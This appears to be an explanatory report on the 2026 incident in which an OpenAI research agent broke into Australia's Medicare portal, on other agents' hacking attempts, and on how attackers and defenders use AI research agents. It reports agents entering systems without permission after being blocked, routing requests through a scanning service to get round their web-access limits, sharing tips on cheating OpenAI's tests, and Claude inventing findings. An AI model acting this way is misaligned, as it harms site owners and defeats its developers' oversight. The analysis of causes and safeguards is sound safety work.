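Information Age reconstructed what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. The agent broke into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI did not notice the breach at the time. After its agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company began to search billions of earlier training and test runs for similar cases.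 Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August.

OpenAI waited another four weeks. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) gives 84 days because it counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

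Services Australia's cybersecurity team found the email the afternoon after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Some government staff then worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, while attending the United Nations General Assembly in New York.

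The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* faults both OpenAI and the government. It calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government had tested its procedures against malicious attacks but had not designed them to recognise an incident like this one. Officials were unsure whether the breach was anything new, so they did not consider its wider importance early. But the government's nine days were a small part of the total delay, and a direct call from OpenAI to senior officials would probably have shortened them.

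### What the agent read and wrote

OpenAI's account changed over the weeks. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported that the agent had created a small test file on the server and read it back. According to Novaknown, OpenAI's public account two weeks later did not confirm that the agent had written anything, although Albanese was saying at the time that it had. OpenAI published a fuller account with its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 29 September in Australia. The table takes the government's version from Albanese's remarks, as reported by Novaknown, Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

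| Account | What the agent read | What the agent wrote | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's email, 10 September | Parts of internal program files and settings, and a list of files | A small test file | No evidence of access |
| OpenAI in public, 24 September | Aggregate health statistics and internal file names | No confirmation | No evidence of access |
| The government, 24 September | Public and non-public files | Files on an internal server | No access, as far as it knew |
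| OpenAI's apology, 29 September | Internal files, source code, credentials and aggregate statistics | Files | No access to individual patient records |

Both sides now agree that the agent read non-public material and wrote to the server, and neither has found any sign that it saw patient records. Aggregate statistics are totals for groups of people, so they do not normally reveal anything about one patient.

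Credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to a system, are the most worrying item in the table. OpenAI's September email said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed any. The company's later admission shows that its first review was incomplete. Stolen credentials can open further systems, but Albanese said there had been no wider compromise of the government's network, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). In November, he described the direct effects of the breach as minor.

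### Other sites that agents tried to enter

OpenAI's apology covered three other Australian sites. At the Victorian Agency for Health Information, agents used an access key that the site had left exposed and retrieved survey totals and settings. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this the agency meant to be public. In New South Wales, a model used the public crime map of the Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, which returned operational logs and configuration details along with ordinary data. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), agents tried and failed to get past the access controls, and the statistics they took appear to have been public.

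*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes traces of similar activity that Transluce, a non-profit AI research organisation, found in the public records of a service that scans web addresses for threats. Agents appear to have used the service to get around limits on their own web access. The records contained tens of thousands of their requests, including attempts to hack AIHW, Data USA (a statistics site) and the University of New Mexico's digital library.

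A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported two failed attempts found in the records of a Portuguese web archive. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, at least one of them a crude hacking attempt. The department said it saw no effect on its services. At Library and Archives Canada, 13 of 899 requests were attacks. The agents there seem to have been looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911.

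| Site | Known result | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Agent broke in and took non-public files | OpenAI confirms it |
| Victorian Agency for Health Information | Agents used an exposed key, and the status of the data is unclear | OpenAI confirms it |
| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | A public tool gave out logs and configuration details | OpenAI confirms it |
| AIHW | Attempts to pass access controls failed | OpenAI confirms it |
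| Data USA | Attempt apparently failed | Transluce links it to agents that OpenAI has acknowledged |
| US Department of Education | Attempt failed | Strong circumstantial evidence |
| University of New Mexico | Attempt apparently failed | No direct link |
| Library and Archives Canada | Attempts apparently failed | Similar behaviour only |

Most of the other activity fell short of hacking. Agents collected data aggressively from the websites of the White House, agencies in five states and several US federal departments, sometimes against a site's stated rules. Cable and colleagues found no case in these records of an agent obtaining non-public information.

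Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics start-up, also relied on public data but reached a more worrying conclusion after a 48-hour investigation. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) report in *Rogue Agents Investigation* that agents got into staging environments, the test versions of websites that owners normally keep from the public. Some records had vanished or were inaccessible, so the company could not rule out access to sensitive data. It found that agents had taken data from 55 sites between March and 20 September, including the FBI's crime statistics site and that of the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that most of that data was public.

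Asymmetric sells this kind of investigation, and two days is very little time for one. But its caution about missing records is justified and applies equally to Transluce's findings. Outsiders could find traces of requests that passed through a public service, but requests sent directly to a website would appear only in the site's and OpenAI's records.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. At the four Australian sites in its apology, the incidents ranged from an agent running commands on a server to the retrieval of public tables, so the total is not a count of break-ins. Information Age reports that at least five Australian government sites were affected. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI knew of no Australian cases beyond those already public.

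### How outsiders traced the agents

Transluce had no access to OpenAI's systems, so it had to infer who ran the agents. Its best evidence for AIHW and Data USA is that the requests matched the targets, methods and timing of a large group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own. Fortune (2026) reported that this group had also used a public wiki to exchange tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. Much of the activity on the scanning service collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki.

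More than 10,000 requests to the Department of Education carried a label beginning with "oai". Almost all of these were for data needed to answer one question in DeepSearchQA, Google's public set of test questions for research agents. The question asked which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of pupils who reported racial harassment. This match is good evidence that the agents were doing research rather than looking for security flaws. It is weaker evidence of who ran them, since any developer can use the questions and anyone could add the label.

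Similar behaviour alone is even weaker evidence of which company's agent was responsible. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a volunteer's report that models from MiniMax, Zhipu and xAI also tried to get around a US government site's restrictions during tests, though none is known to have succeeded. Cable and colleagues therefore do not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, although the attempts resemble other activity by its agents.

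The government says the agent tried AIHW before it broke into the Medicare portal, but the attempts that Cable and colleagues found took place on 20 and 21 June, after the break-in. Agents may have gone back to AIHW, or several agents may have been working on the same question. OpenAI's records could show what happened.

### When a refusal becomes an obstacle

ShadowLeak and the planted forum comments both required someone to write text for an agent to read, but nobody did so in the Medicare case. A detector for hidden instructions would therefore have found nothing. The lethal trifecta does not describe the danger either, because the agent had no access to a private mailbox. Luo and colleagues include a grade for failures without an attacker, but their survey deals mainly with harm to the person who relies on the report. In this case, the agent harmed an organisation that had never asked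 it for anything.

Suppose the homeowner's agent is looking for the average heating bill for old brick houses and finds that an energy regulator keeps the figures behind a login. A human researcher would normally treat the login as a limit, and could ask the regulator for the figures, use an older table, or write that the figures are not public. An agent may instead treat the login as a technical fault and keep trying other ways in.

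Cable and colleagues describe this kind of escalation in a 6 March search for Thai drug-enforcement statistics, where each failure led an agent to try something more elaborate. In the three hacking attempts they found in May and June, agents attacked only after ordinary ways of getting the data had failed. None of these agents appears to have had a task related to cybersecurity.

Training may explain the behaviour. If a model is rewarded for correct answers and not penalised for entering a system without permission, training will favour whatever finds the answer, including unauthorised entry. Cable and colleagues say their records are consistent with agents having learned this behaviour over one or more training runs, but that the records do not prove it. The MosaicLeaks experiments offer some indirect support, because rewarding small models only for solving research tasks made them leak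 more private information.

Adding a penalty greatly reduced the leaks in that experiment, and a penalty for trespassing might work too. But the training program would have to recognise a trespass, and even people may disagree about what counts as one. OpenAI still cannot say how much of the Victorian health data was off limits.

Limits outside the model do not depend on what it has learned. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, told Smalley and Greig that developers should not rely on a system to contain itself, and called for strong isolation and independent enforcement. CaMeL follows the same principle, but it guards against untrusted text, and this breach came from the agent's own plan. Separate software that restricted which requests the agent could send might have prevented the breach.

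### The duty to tell the victim

Kwon said OpenAI delayed after August because it wanted to establish more of the facts and because staff saw the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical contacts. He conceded that it is better to warn a victim with partial information than to wait. Even after the four-week wait, the email was wrong about the credentials.

The attempts on AIHW show a different weakness in voluntary disclosure. OpenAI judged the case too minor to meet its own threshold for notification, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". Yet in its apology, OpenAI mentioned failed attempts to get past access controls. A site's operator would want to know about such attempts, if only to check that they had failed.

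The government review recommends that Australia consider a legal duty to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time, including cases where an agent behaves in ways its developer did not intend. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. But Carly Kind, Australia's privacy commissioner, said that companies calling for regulation may not realise how far existing rules already cover them, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

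A deadline for reporting known incidents, even an immediate one, would have saved at most 29 of the 83 days before the email. The other 54 or so passed before OpenAI had recorded the breach. To shorten that period, the company would have had to monitor its agents better in June.

Searching old runs is also expensive. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, much of it with its own models running on around 7,000 dedicated chips. Smaller developers probably cannot afford that, so it is more important for them to detect such behaviour as it happens.

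### Who is liable when nobody meant to break in

Several Australian AI experts called for OpenAI to be prosecuted. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

Laws against computer intrusion are hard to apply here because they generally target people who knowingly enter a system without permission. OpenAI's staff had asked a question about skin medicines, and the company says it did not intend what followed. A court cannot try the agent, even though the agent seems to have kept looking for a way in after AIHW blocked it.

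One of the review's 18 recommendations, a "failure to prevent" offence, would avoid this problem. A company would commit the offence if its model caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity and home affairs, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

Such an offence suits these cases better, because a court would examine the company's precautions instead of looking for a guilty mind. A prosecutor could point out that OpenAI had connected a model with reduced safeguards to the live internet. OpenAI could answer that nobody had yet seen an agent break into a government site, though it could not use that defence for a later breach. But a company that fears charges has less reason to search its records. The Medicare breach is known only because OpenAI searched its own, so the law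 should punish concealment more severely than an honest and prompt report.

Albanese's government says it has accepted all 18 recommendations. It plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 and create a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to report incidents quickly or refuse independent checks of their models. The AI Safety Institute, a government body, would assess the models. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people qualified to do this work.

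The law is also unsettled for agents that act on a customer's instructions. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity in a US federal court over Comet, an AI browser that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon argued that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's, and that Perplexity had disguised it as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that a user's agent should have the same access as the user.

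That defence would not have helped OpenAI, because no user with a right to the internal files had sent the agent. The New South Wales case is harder, because a public tool returned the material. A visitor has permission to use such a tool, but probably not to collect everything it reveals by mistake. Courts will need a clearer answer because agents may come across such mistakes often, while human visitors rarely look for them.

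### How a website could recognise an agent

A website can set rules for agents only if it can tell them from people. A cooperative agent can state its name in each request and add a digital signature so the site can check that the name is genuine. The site can then admit the agent, limit it to certain pages or turn it away, and the site's owner knows whom to contact if something goes wrong.

This does not work if the agent's requests pass through someone else's service, as those in Transluce's records did. The requests then reach the website from the address of the scanning service or web archive, which hides the agent's developer. The differences in speed between agent products may also disappear. The "oai" labels helped investigators months later, but few site operators would have known in June what they meant.

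Sites can do more by limiting every visitor's behaviour, regardless of identity. A cap on requests would have slowed the agents that contacted the Department of Education more than 200,000 times in a day. Operators of services that fetch pages for others could impose a similar cap. But a cap would not have fixed the underlying problem with the Medicare portal, which was that visitors could run commands without an account.

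Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, because criminals could deliberately use agents to do what OpenAI's agent had done by accident. The advice is uncomfortable coming from the company responsible for the break-in, but the government review similarly recommends that agencies replace old technology, connect fewer systems to the internet and use AI to defend themselves.

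### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI says it has cut off live internet access in the research environments where it trains and tests such models. Agents there now read stored copies of web pages, much as ChatGPT does in Lockdown Mode. This is the most convincing of the changes, because an agent cannot run commands on a server it cannot reach, however it was trained. But an agent also cannot run a new database query on a stored page, and a question about spending in particular communities may require one.

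The company has also expanded its monitoring. It says the current system would have detected the activity in Australia and alerted staff to review it urgently. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now reports incidents immediately and intervenes at once if it finds that its agents are capable of unauthorised actions. A low double-digit percentage of its computing power now goes to improving alignment, which means making models act as people intend. OpenAI promised Australia money for cyber defences and a local task force. Albanese said the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

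The block on live access applies to OpenAI's research environments. Its public products still need to browse the live web to be useful, so they depend on the safeguards that the internal model partly lacked. Other developers face the same problem. Anthropic said in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, although it told the Australian committee that it had looked for unauthorised access to the country's government systems and found none.

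Cable and colleagues found similar requests on the scanning service as late as 16 September, more than a month after OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach. The researchers do not show who was running the agents that made these requests.

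## How attackers use the ability to search and combine public information

Some people question AI models to plan attacks, whereas the Medicare breach began with an innocent question. In 2025 and 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that state-linked groups and criminals had used commercial models to research organisations, their staff and their software. Much of what they looked up was public, and the models mainly saved them work. That still matters because it makes it worthwhile to investigate people whom nobody would have investigated by hand.

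Most of these cases involved ordinary chatbots and coding agents rather than products sold as "deep research". The attackers still wanted a model to gather and organize scattered facts, much as those products do.

### What attackers looked up

Security specialists call this stage of an attack reconnaissance. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes several hacking groups that used Google's Gemini model for reconnaissance in late 2025.

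| Group | Linked to | What it researched | What Google saw next |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC6418 | Not known | Email addresses and account credentials | Phishing emails to all of those accounts |
| Temp.HEX | China | Individuals, including some in Pakistan, and separatist organisations | Similar targets in Pakistan in the group's campaign |
| APT42 | Iran | Official email addresses and targets' possible business partners | Invented personas to win a target's trust |
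| UNC2970 | North Korea | Security and defence companies, their technical jobs and salaries | No specific attack reported |
| APT31 | China | Software weaknesses at specific US targets | No specific attack reported |

Three months later, in the May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google reported that attackers, like other users, most often use language models for research and solving technical problems. Some had asked who worked under whom in the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies. One tried to find out the exact computer model a particular person used.

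OpenAI described similar requests in its October 2025 report on malicious uses of its models. One user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, asked ChatGPT who funded an X account critical of that government. Another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes three cases of groups using AI to gather intelligence. An Iranian-linked group built a system around Claude that compiled profiles of hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. A group of Chinese speakers, at least two of them undergraduates, ran 13 agents on a schedule to collect material from public websites, including US military ones. In another Chinese operation, one office used Claude to write files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Taiwanese church leaders, noting anything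 that might be used as leverage. According to Anthropic, this work once occupied many teams of analysts.

### How the companies noticed

A single request for salary data or an organisation chart looks harmless, since job applicants and sales staff ask for the same things. Google says UNC2970's searches blurred the distinction between professional research and reconnaissance. AI companies therefore have to judge an account by its whole pattern of use and what they know about its owner from other sources.

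Automated filters catch some of this activity, and investigators then look for connected accounts. Google also exploited the attackers' mistakes in hiding their identities. A tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned to its platform led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in Kenya.

These methods reveal only what happens on a company's own service. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, a Chinese-linked group that attacked US medical facilities ran its own model on cloud computers it had broken into. AI vendors can't monitor attackers who have no account with them, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless attackers.

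### What the models added

Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, recalled that up to January 2025 attackers had used Gemini mostly to be more productive. OpenAI found in October 2025 that groups had added AI to old methods to work faster and had gained no new means of attack from its models. In February 2026, Google still saw no breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat.

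Assessments have since become more pessimistic, mainly because attackers now let agents act instead of just asking them for advice. ITPro describes a criminal who used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours. In November, Google subtitled its latest *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Anthropic points out that none of the attacks in its September report depended on a wholly new technique, but they required less labour. A lone activist could run a campaign that would once have needed a team.

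The most systematic evidence comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study by Anthropic staff (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) of 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified the accounts' activity using ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Developing tools was the most common use, at 69% of accounts. Only 6.5% used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, but those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 across all accounts.

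The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. This is limited evidence of a growing threat because Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, devised the score themselves, and acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score also measures how worrying an account's activity is, not whether an attack would have succeeded.

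None of the companies could compare a group's results with what it would have achieved without AI. Their commercial interests could also bias their reports in either direction, because a developer may be tempted to make its model sound powerful but also to play down how often it is misused. The evidence that AI really helped is fairly strong where the companies report a close match between a group's research and a later attack, as with UNC6418. For UNC2970's salary searches, a search engine might have worked nearly as well.

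### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports the company's estimate that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the work, from reconnaissance to preparing stolen data for removal. Anthropic called the attack the first reported case of its kind.

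The estimate covers only the labour. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work. The attackers therefore had to check its results, much as a reader has to check a research agent's report.

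Many security specialists were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticised the lack of indicators of compromise, the technical traces other organisations could have used to look for the same attackers. Without them, outsiders could not test Anthropic's account. Others noted that the group had relied on widely available hacking tools, which existing defences should detect. Anthropic also corrected its first announcement, which had greatly exaggerated how many requests the AI made per second.

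The criticism of the missing evidence was fair, and Anthropic's September 2026 report includes such indicators for many of its cases. Some of those cases also have outside support. For instance, Microsoft had already described how a Russian-linked group attacked hotel guests through the Wi-Fi. The objection about ordinary tools is less persuasive, because Anthropic's main claim was about who operated them. Guru and colleagues gave the 2025 group the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts did. It stood out because its agent linked the techniques with little supervision.

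### Putting names to anonymous accounts

MosaicLeaks showed how harmless queries can reveal a secret when combined, and a person's posts can reveal their identity in the same way. Suppose a member of the heat-pump forum mentions, over several years, a brick house from the 1930s, a job at a dental practice and a prize at a local dog show. Perhaps only one person fits all three details, even though thousands fit each one.

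In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tested how well language models can make such connections. They removed direct identifiers from the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and gave the posts to an agent with web access. The agent correctly named about two-thirds of the users, and about 90% of the identifications it made were right. Each attempt cost a few dollars at most.

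The researchers also built three datasets for which they knew the correct matches. One paired Hacker News accounts with LinkedIn profiles, another paired accounts across film communities on Reddit, and the third split individual users' Reddit histories into two periods. In the best case, the models matched 68% of accounts at 90% precision, while the best older method matched almost none.

The models matched far more of the people who had written more. At the same precision, they matched about 3% of Reddit users who had discussed one film in both communities, but about 48% of those who had discussed ten or more. When the agent worked from interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed, it identified only about 7% of 125 scientists, according to the researchers' own manual check.

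For ethical reasons, the researchers ran the Hacker News experiments on people who had linked their accounts to their real names, instead of exposing those who wanted to stay hidden. That was the right choice, but people who don't mind being known probably reveal more than a careful whistleblower does, so the reported rates are likely too high for the people with the most to lose. The researchers also withheld details that would have made the attack easier to repeat.

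A system with 90% precision would do a lot of damage at scale. If it matched the Hacker News results on 10,000 accounts, it would name about 6,700 people correctly and about 740 wrongly. A government looking for critics might not check which names were correct.

### Personalised phishing

Phishing messages trick people into handing over passwords or opening harmful files. They work better when they mention the recipient's job or interests, but finding those details used to take time. In a 2024 experiment, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues had AI models research 101 volunteers online and write to them. 54% of recipients clicked a link in the models' emails. The rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing messages. The groups were small, so the true rates for models and experts may differ somewhat, but the gap from ordinary phishing is too large to be chance.

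In a 2025 study by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, AI-written phishing emails deceived 11% of 108 older volunteers, a more vulnerable group than earlier work had tested. Because the emails and participants were different, the lower figure does not mean that phishing has become less effective.

Real attackers now use models for more than writing the first message to a victim. Google describes groups using them to keep up a friendly conversation until the victim trusts the sender. The Russian-linked group in Anthropic's September report built target lists from public sources and automated much of the rest of its operation, including sending emails and watching for successful break-ins. Its operators stepped in mainly to adjust the system. Spelling mistakes and odd phrasing, which many people learned to look for, are no longer a useful warning.

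Phishing nevertheless fell by 8.6% between the two halves of the year among the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. Attackers may have moved to other models for phishing or turned to more valuable uses of Claude, and either explanation fits the data.

### Harmful reports and weaker refusals

Research agents can also be less cautious than the chatbots they are built on. A study that Luo and colleagues review found that agents sometimes produced harmful reports for requests that a chatbot would refuse. The reports were better organised and more practical than anything the researchers got from ordinary chat.

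Training a model to search may make it easier to misuse. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Is Unsafe* (2025), Yang, Padarha and colleagues found that models trained this way kept many of the refusals they had learned earlier, but that these became easier to undo. They tested small open models, so commercial products may behave differently. But the cause they suggest also appears in MosaicLeaks and perhaps in the Medicare breach: the training rewarded useful searches regardless of whether the search itself could do harm.

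A vendor that tests only the underlying chatbot could therefore miss the problem. It would have to test the finished agent, including the searches it makes.

### Is public information dangerous?

A sceptic could reply that this gives attackers nothing new. Companies publish their directors' names, people choose what they post, and a determined spy could always read this information. On this view, a model that summarises public pages is no more to blame than a search engine or a telephone directory.

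That is a good argument when a well-funded attacker wants a single fact. Long before chatbots existed, an intelligence service that wanted to know about a particular minister would have paid someone to find out. Anyone with a browser could also have found most of the details in Google's table in an afternoon.

The argument is much weaker when there are many targets. Suppose an investigator needs three hours to identify the owner of an anonymous account and charges $50 an hour. Identifying 10,000 people would take 30,000 hours and cost $1.5 million. At $4 each, an agent could try to identify the same number for $40,000. The posts are equally public in both cases, but a small police force or an obsessive individual could afford only the agent. People who stayed anonymous only because identifying them wasn't worth the effort lose the most.

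Combining public information also creates new information. In 1989, the US Supreme Court ruled that the FBI could withhold a compiled criminal record even though the individual entries were public in courthouses around the country. The court reasoned that gathering the entries in one place affected privacy in a way that the scattered originals did not.

Anthropic's September report describes a French-speaking activist who used Claude to build a search site from tens of millions of leaked and stolen records, so that anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. Many of those records had never been lawfully public, so the case is worse than anything a research agent could do with open web pages. But much of the harm came from combining the records, which used to require a team of programmers and which one person can now do.

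A vendor can't sensibly treat every public fact as a hazard. The effort and scale involved in collecting the facts are better guides. A vendor can ignore a request for one company's address, but a system that compiles files on thousands of private citizens deserves attention, even if every line comes from a public page.

### Bans, filters and vetted access

Google and Anthropic say they disabled the accounts in the cases described above. A ban interrupts the work and is easy to justify once investigators have found a pattern, but it comes late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. By the time Anthropic banned the account, the system was running on local computers with a different model, so the ban did not stop it.

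Banned users also come back. Google's May report describes a market for tools that open accounts automatically or pool many accounts to hide who is using them. Other attackers steal access. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on legitimate customers' keys, so the activity appeared to come from those customers. Companies that use AI models can help by guarding their keys as carefully as passwords.

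Filters act earlier, by refusing or blocking requests as they arrive, and they stopped some of the worst ones. Claude refused to help name real people as militants in the Central African Republic and turned down requests for covert interrogation in a Chinese operation against Uyghurs. But Anthropic admits that its safeguards were uneven. After one refusal, a user linked to the Chinese police rephrased the request and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". Claude also refused when two Iranian units asked for profiles of people, but it often helped them write profiling software.

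This second failure is hard to fix because much of the work is dual-use, meaning it can be used for protection as well as harm. A market researcher might also use software that analyses social media. A strict filter would also block security staff who need to know what attackers can find out about their company.

Vetted access is meant to ease that conflict. Anthropic blocks the most dangerous requests on its strongest models outright, and its Cyber Verification Program lets approved defenders continue with riskier dual-use work. It also uses Project Glasswing to study what its most capable model can do before a wider release. Vetting makes sense for specialised work such as finding software flaws, which has few enough legitimate users to check.

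A vetting scheme also gives attackers a new target, because they can try to get in through the least careful organisation it admits. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt to reach the model failed, but the group stole other access keys.

Vetting users is of little use against reconnaissance. Anthropic can ask a security firm to prove its identity before helping it test a network, but no vendor could demand the same from everyone who looks up a company's finance director. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit bulk downloads of users' posts to make them harder to collect. This would not affect ordinary readers, but it would not remove copies that other people have already made.

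## How defenders use the same ability

Defenders can gather scattered facts about attackers, just as attackers do about their targets. In July 2025, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before attackers who already knew of it could exploit it. Big Sleep worked from clues supplied by Google's threat intelligence staff, who gather information about attackers, their tools and the weaknesses they use.

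### How Google found the SQLite flaw

Google DeepMind and Project Zero, a Google security team, built Big Sleep to search software for unknown flaws. Google announced the agent's first real find, also in SQLite, in November 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*.

In the 2025 case, Google's staff noticed traces of a group preparing a zero-day attack, which uses a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. They couldn't tell which flaw the group meant to use. A company spokesperson explained in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* that the staff passed their limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to identify the flaw.

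SQLite's developers released a corrected version on 28 June 2025, according to a post on a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2025, *SQLite*). Google published the details on 15 July. That day, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *A summer of security* (2025) that the company believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw.

### What outsiders can check

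| Google's account | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| SQLite had a serious flaw | SQLite's developers confirmed and fixed it |
| Big Sleep discovered it | The official record credits a Google analyst "with assistance from Google Big Sleep" |
| Attackers knew about it and were preparing to use it | Google's word only |
| Google stopped them in time | No public record of an attack |

The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), names Vlad Stolyarov as the analyst. It describes a smaller role for Big Sleep than Walker does, and the public evidence doesn't show how Stolyarov and Big Sleep divided the work. Google declined to tell The Record who the attackers were or what clues it had found.

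The US cybersecurity agency CISA also keeps a note on whether anyone has exploited the flaw. On 15 July the note read "none", according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025). It now reads "poc", meaning that a demonstration exists but no attack is known. That fits Google's account, but the record would look the same if nobody had been about to attack.

Sources also disagree about how severe the flaw is. Walker called it critical, but Google's entry in the official record scores it 7.2 out of 10, or "high". INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), a page from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists that score beside a 9.8, or "critical", from an older scoring system. The lower score assumes a difficult attack by someone who already has some access, while the higher one assumes an easy attack by anyone. SQLite's developers say the attacker must already be able to run their own commands in the database,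 which fits the lower score better. They also warn that outsiders write these vulnerability records and often get details wrong.

### From security notices to a ranked list

Few organisations search for unknown flaws themselves. More of them keep up with the flaws and attacks that others report. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft's analysts do this. They choose which articles deserve attention, search for further evidence, and write a report. One incident typically takes them several hours.

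An agent can do a first version of this work by reading software makers' notices, security research and incident reports, comparing them with a list of the organisation's systems, and drafting a ranked list for an analyst. Suppose the heat-pump maker's agent reads 40 new notices one morning. It sets aside 36 that concern software the firm doesn't use and ranks the other four.

| Rank | System | Severity score | What the agent found | Suggested action |
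|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff remote-login server | 7.5 | Open to the internet, and two security companies report attacks | Update today |
| 2 | Customer-service database | 7.2 | Customers can reach part of it, but no reported attacks | Update this week |
| 3 | Compressor test bench | 9.8 | Not connected to any network | Update at next maintenance |
| 4 | Office printers | 5.3 | The firm has no record of the version | Ask the supplier |

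A list sorted by score would have put the disconnected test bench first. The analyst still has to check the agent's reasons. The two reports of attacks might both repeat a single blog post, which would make the evidence weaker than it looks. The server might also already have the update.

The 36 discarded notices are also worth checking, because software often contains other software. Many products include SQLite without their buyers knowing, so it may be missing from the firm's list of systems. An agent that matches only product names would then discard a relevant notice.

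### How agents score on defensive work

Researchers have tested different parts of this work, and the results range from excellent to dismal.

| Test | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| CyberSOCEval (2025) | Answer questions about threat reports shown as images | About 53% correct |
| CyberThreat-Eval (March 2026) | Choose articles worth an analyst's time | 40% of chosen articles were worth it |
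| CTI-REALM (March 2026, later updated) | Turn a threat report into a rule that detects the attack | 0.685 out of 1 |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark (April 2026) | Find attacks in raw logs without guidance | 3.8% of malicious events |
| Beyond Success Rate (July 2026) | Answer questions about a recorded attack | 93.9% of points |

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests models with 588 multiple-choice questions about 45 threat reports. An answer counts only if the model picks every correct option and no wrong one, so random guessing would score about 1.7%. Models scored 43% to 53% when given the reports as images, and 5 to 10 percentage points more when given the text. On a second set of questions, about the behaviour of malicious programs, they scored 23% to 34%. Reasoning at length helped models less than it does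 in mathematics or programming. All the models predate GPT-5 and Claude 4, so the scores are a baseline for later work.

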